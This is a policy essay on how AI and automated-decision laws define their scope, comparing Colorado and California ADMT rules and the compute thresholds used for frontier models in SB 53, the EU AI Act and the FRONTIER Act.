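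A related proposal would keep the EU's risk-based rules but apply them to all digital technology. In Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?*, Raimond Dufour and three co-authors argued that the 2021 definition of AI already covered calculators, so the EU might as well drop "AI" and call the law a "Technology Regulation". That would end disputes about whether a system is AI, but the law would then rely entirely on its list of high-risk uses to exclude harmless software.

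### Automated decisions in Colorado and California

Replacing the term "AI" is not enough. In 2017 New York City's council set up a task force on the city's use of AI. The task force had to decide what counted as an "automated decision system". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), one city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems should be subject to oversight.

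Colorado and California have since written rules on "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT). In May 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law to replace the state's earlier act on "high-risk" AI systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by the company xAI could delay it. California's duties for businesses that use ADMT also begin on 1 January 2027.

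Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The law's main duties apply only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome. A consequential decision must concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services.

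California's rule is narrower. The *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency, the CPPA, define automated decision-making technology as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. "Substantially replace" means that a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". For a person's involvement to count, that person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The duties apply to decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care.

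Suppose a lender's software scores loan applicants, and a loan officer reads each score and application before deciding. Colorado's law applies if the score affects the outcome, but California's rule does not apply if the officer understands the score, properly reviews the case and can overrule the software. If the officer simply follows the score without looking at anything else, both apply.

California's broader earlier proposal, the CPPA's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision, including a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use and simplify compliance. It also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the regulations no longer used the term.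 When a commenter asked the agency to put AI back into the definition of ADMT, it replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules already covered ADMT that uses AI.

This is close to what Schuett recommended, but the similarity doesn't show that he influenced the agency. The CPPA says it narrowed the definition in response to public comments and to align with other jurisdictions, and it names the GDPR as one model for its list of significant decisions. Schuett took his definition of automated decision-making from guidance on the GDPR, so the similarity may come from a shared source.

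Judged by the six requirements, Colorado's rule is more at risk of over-inclusion than California's. Its basic definition is so wide that the legislature added long lists of exceptions, from spell-checkers to fraud prevention. California's greater risk is under-inclusion. A business can avoid the rule by training a loan officer and requiring a proper review of the software's score, but a biased score can do as much damage when the officer gives it too much weight as when the software decides alone. The CPPA also removed insurance and criminal justice from its list of decisions. Colorado's rule has a gap too, because it exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise information for human review, and a summary that omits an applicant's best qualifications could still keep that person from getting the job.

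California's rule is more precise than Colorado's phrase "materially influence" because a business can check three stated conditions, although how carefully a reviewer must "analyze" an output is a matter of degree. The Colorado General Assembly allows the state's attorney general to clarify its phrase with examples and presumptions. Until 2030, a company that misreads the phrase will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, so the vagueness should do it less harm.

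Both rules are fairly easy to understand, and businesses have most of the information they need to apply them. A lender knows it is making loans and whether a loan officer reviews them. It is harder to show how much a score influenced the officer, or whether the officer really considered the rest of the file.

Both definitions are also flexible, because neither depends on a list of AI techniques. The lists of covered decisions may need updating, and the CPPA says it may revisit its own. One exception in Colorado's law does depend on technique, because it exempts spreadsheets only if a person has to analyse them and they involve no machine learning. If an employer ranks job applicants with a regression formula in a spreadsheet, whether the law applies could depend on whether that formula counts as machine learning.

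## How far has the argument shaped the rules for frontier AI?

At the end of his paper, Schuett says he thinks his method could also work for artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the emphasis moved from technical approaches to capabilities. The way developers build an AGI would probably affect its risks, but researchers disagree about whether today's methods can produce one at all, so a law that named those methods might not cover it. Defining the scope by application would also help little, because a general system has no particular use, though a law could still separate systems that only answer questions from systems that carry out commands.

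Schuett doubts that anyone can define generality precisely enough, so he suggests that lawmakers instead define capabilities that could lead to AGI. His one example is recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

### Can a law define self-improvement?

This definition does badly on Schuett's own criteria. A spam filter that retrains every night on the messages its users report improves its own performance step by step, as does a Go program that learns by playing against itself, but neither needs an AGI law. The definition leaves out the worrying part, which is recursion, where a system gets better at making improvements and each round speeds up the next.

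It is also under-inclusive, because an AI system that designs and trains a stronger successor improves the successor's performance rather than its own. The company's lawyers would argue that such a system is not covered.

Schuett rated capabilities as precise because many of them, such as a robot's ability to move objects, are either present or absent. Self-improvement comes in degrees, depending on how much of the work people still do. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and what would follow if the agent also ran the experiments and chose the best results. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up critique of a proposed federal framework, the reviewers object that recursive self-improvement has no agreed evaluation method.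 Self-improvement therefore meets only Schuett's criteria of flexibility and perhaps understandability, which is hardly better than the score he gave to "AI".

Lorica distinguishes a system that makes a limited improvement from one that improves the process for generating further improvements. A definition based on that distinction would exclude a spam filter and cover a system that trains its successor. It would still need a limit on how much human direction the process can have and count as self-improvement.

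Bills in Congress have begun to mention AI that can develop or improve AI. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, would require a cabinet secretary to report, among other things, test findings on "automated AI development capabilities". An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026 lists the ability to "autonomously improve", or to "substantially facilitate" autonomous improvement. The second phrase would cover a system that works on its successor, but it could also cover an ordinary coding assistant.

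Three House members released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act around the start of December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body in the Commerce Department, make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources go into new ones. The Center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers concern what a company must do, not which systems the law covers, so a regulator could order a company to keep people in charge of its research without first deciding whether any particular system is self-improving.

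### The documented link

Schuett's six requirements for a legal definition entered the debate on frontier AI through a footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper used the term "frontier AI models" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for a law, and they discussed how to write a better one in Appendix A. The footnote lists all six requirements in Schuett's order and almost in his words, and it cites him.

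Schuett is one of the paper's 24 authors, so the footnote shows that he brought his criteria into an influential group, not that other people adopted them independently.

The appendix adds that a developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover a model, because regulation might apply to the model's development as well as its release. Schuett had asked only that the necessary information typically be available, without saying when. The timing matters because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest that a definition could rely on inputs such as data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). This is in tension with Schuett's advice to define AGI by its capabilities. Compute also doesn't fit neatly into his three categories, because it is part of how developers make a model but doesn't identify a method.

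One option in the appendix is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). The authors estimated that the compute alone for such a training run would cost nearly $100 million or more, so a developer who crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply. But better algorithms could let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, and someone could take an openly released model from below the threshold and train it further. To address the first problem, they suggested lowering the threshold by formula as models improve on standard tests, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. For the second, they suggested minimal rules on releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. They did not recommend any of these options outright or call any of them fully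 satisfying.

There is little evidence that the argument has had influence beyond Schuett's own circle. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which Schuett co-wrote, cites his article on material scope and treats compute thresholds as an initial filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler, who were his colleagues at GovAI, warn that a low threshold may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive. Schuett uses the same terms, but he took them from a textbook on regulation. The Institute for Law & AI, which has published much of the legal work on defining frontier models, grew out of the organisation he helped to found.

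Mökander and colleagues, who referred readers to Schuett for legal definitions, are a more independent example, but they were writing about governance inside companies. No official document on frontier AI is known to rely on his paper. Legislatures seldom credit scholars, so the absence of his name from statutes is weak evidence that the paper had no influence.

### Where the laws draw the line

Whatever its source, the idea of a compute threshold spread quickly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares the early versions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained two definitions. The first was based on capabilities, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to create chemical or biological weapons. The second was based on compute and was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote a better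 one. Only the second definition determined which models developers had to report.

| Measure | Compute line (operations) | Other conditions or routes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department could set new technical conditions | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact | In force |
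| California SB 1047, final text (2024) | 10²⁶ | Training must also cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | Duties rise with revenue and AI spending | Introduced, since revised |

SB 1047 became narrower during drafting as its definition of covered models changed from an "or" test to an "and" test. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have included capable models built with less compute. In the final text, the legislature dropped the performance test and required that training use more than 10²⁶ operations *and* cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, the bill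 would have covered fewer of the models above the compute threshold.

California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 followed. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

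SB 53, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which is nearly the wording of the EU AI Act. But the meaning of "infer" does not affect which models California's frontier rules cover, because those rules apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that already excludes simple software such as spreadsheets. The California definition is therefore a clearer example of an "empty shell" than the EU proposal for which Schuett coined the phrase.

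The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word in Section 2, although it prints the threshold as "10✖26", presumably a typesetting error for 10^26. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since published a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.

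The July text comes close to making Schuett's first two requirements, that a scope be neither over- nor under-inclusive relative to the law's aim, a legal duty. It requires a Commerce Department official to set the thresholds so that they include the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. But the official may only raise the thresholds. If new algorithms made a model below them dangerous, the official would have to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account but couldn't lower the thresholds to cover it. The resemblance to Schuett's requirements isn't evidence of his influence, since any careful drafter might want a scope that fits the law's purpose.

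### California's definition and the six requirements

Of Schuett's criteria, SB 53 best meets practicability. Developers plan the compute for a large training run in advance because it is expensive, and the companies that rent out the chips can check the amount. Heim and Koessler add that developers can't easily evade a compute threshold, because using less compute generally makes a model less capable.

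The definition is also precise, although nobody has standardised how to count operations, and some experts would count different operations than the laws do. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. California also counts later training, which adds more to the total now that developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. A developer close to the threshold could dispute the total. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that most will not be close, because models tend to differ in compute by orders of magnitude.

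Anyone can understand that a model is covered above a certain number of operations, but few people could say how much computing 10²⁶ operations is. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁶ would therefore take about 10,000 of them running for a year. The people with duties under the law can judge from this whether a given chatbot is covered, though a member of the public can't.

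The definition will probably become more over-inclusive with time. When the executive order and SB 1047 set the line at 10²⁶, the most capable models had used at most half that, so no one knew what models above the line could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If all of those models could help someone build a biological weapon, the law should cover them all. But many will be well behind the best ones, and regulators will know by then what models of that size can do. In the meantime, California's revenue test will spare smaller developers the heaviest duties.

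Under-inclusion is the more serious failure. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. It then built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and when R1 came out in January 2025, it rivalled the best American reasoning models then available. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

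Specialised models also fall outside the rules. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. SB 53 doesn't cover such a system, because it isn't a foundation model. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow systems out of their own proposal because they thought more targeted laws would suit them better. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models was one attempt at a targeted rule.

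These failures arise because a legislature that wants to reduce risk uses capability as a proxy for risk, and then compute as a proxy for capability. The *Legal Considerations* paper warns that such layered proxies easily drift away from a law's purpose. It gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers kept exceeding the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless.

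A threshold could still work well if someone kept it current, but SB 53 is not very flexible. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An agency would not necessarily be faster. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, report that the US Food and Drug Administration takes three and a half years on average to issue a rule. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest training runs would grow 128-fold in three and a half years. Congress can shorten the procedure, and minor changes to a definition may take less time.

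### Alternatives to a compute threshold

A law could define frontier models directly by what they can do. The definition would then keep up with better algorithms, and whether it covered DeepSeek's model would depend on that model's capabilities. But regulators would not know whether a model was covered until after it was trained, which is the drawback that led Anderljung and colleagues to use compute. Good tests of general-purpose models are also hard to design. Defining models by their risk would be more direct still, and could exempt a very capable model that had proved safe, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

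Novelty is a third possible criterion. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of any chemical that is not on a government list of known substances, and an AI law could likewise cover models whose abilities regulators don't yet understand. Some of Schuett's co-authors on *Frontier AI Regulation* preferred a definition of this kind, based on whether development aims at new and broad capabilities. The scope would update automatically, because models would leave the category as regulators became familiar with them. But the law would need a separate rule for models already known to be dangerous, since they would no longer be novel. Someone would also have to decide how different a model must be to count as new, when a small change in the training data might matter more than a large change in compute.

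Combining several thresholds may work better than using any one alone. The 2025 California Report, by a working group that the state's governor had convened, favoured combinations, and Arnold and Bernardo urged the group to pair compute with capability. Compute would be used before training to identify the models that deserve attention, and tests of the finished model would then determine its developer's duties. Heim and Koessler recommend much the same sequence. It largely solves the problem of timing, but if only models above the compute threshold are tested, the rule still misses capable models below it. The EU's rule avoids this by letting the Commission designate such a model anyway, though this leaves its developer with less certainty.

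The other possibility is to regulate companies. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this, suggesting that a law could apply to developers that spend above a certain amount on AI research. Spending is easy to audit, and a company with many models would not have to classify each one. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach. In its July text, a "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and a "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to investment avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates". But the bill applies these tests only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model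 above 10²⁶ operations, so it can still miss risky models trained with less compute, and it can also miss risky models from small companies.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to developer-level thresholds because compute is clear, measurable and verifiable, and tracks risk. They separately argue that foundation models need their own rules because the special problems come from the models, not their developers. This second argument counts against regulating by developer when the danger is a single model that a small company could build or release. It is weaker for automated research, in which many models, some of which the company may never release, work together on the next one. A law that covered the company could limit that work without defining recursive self-improvement.
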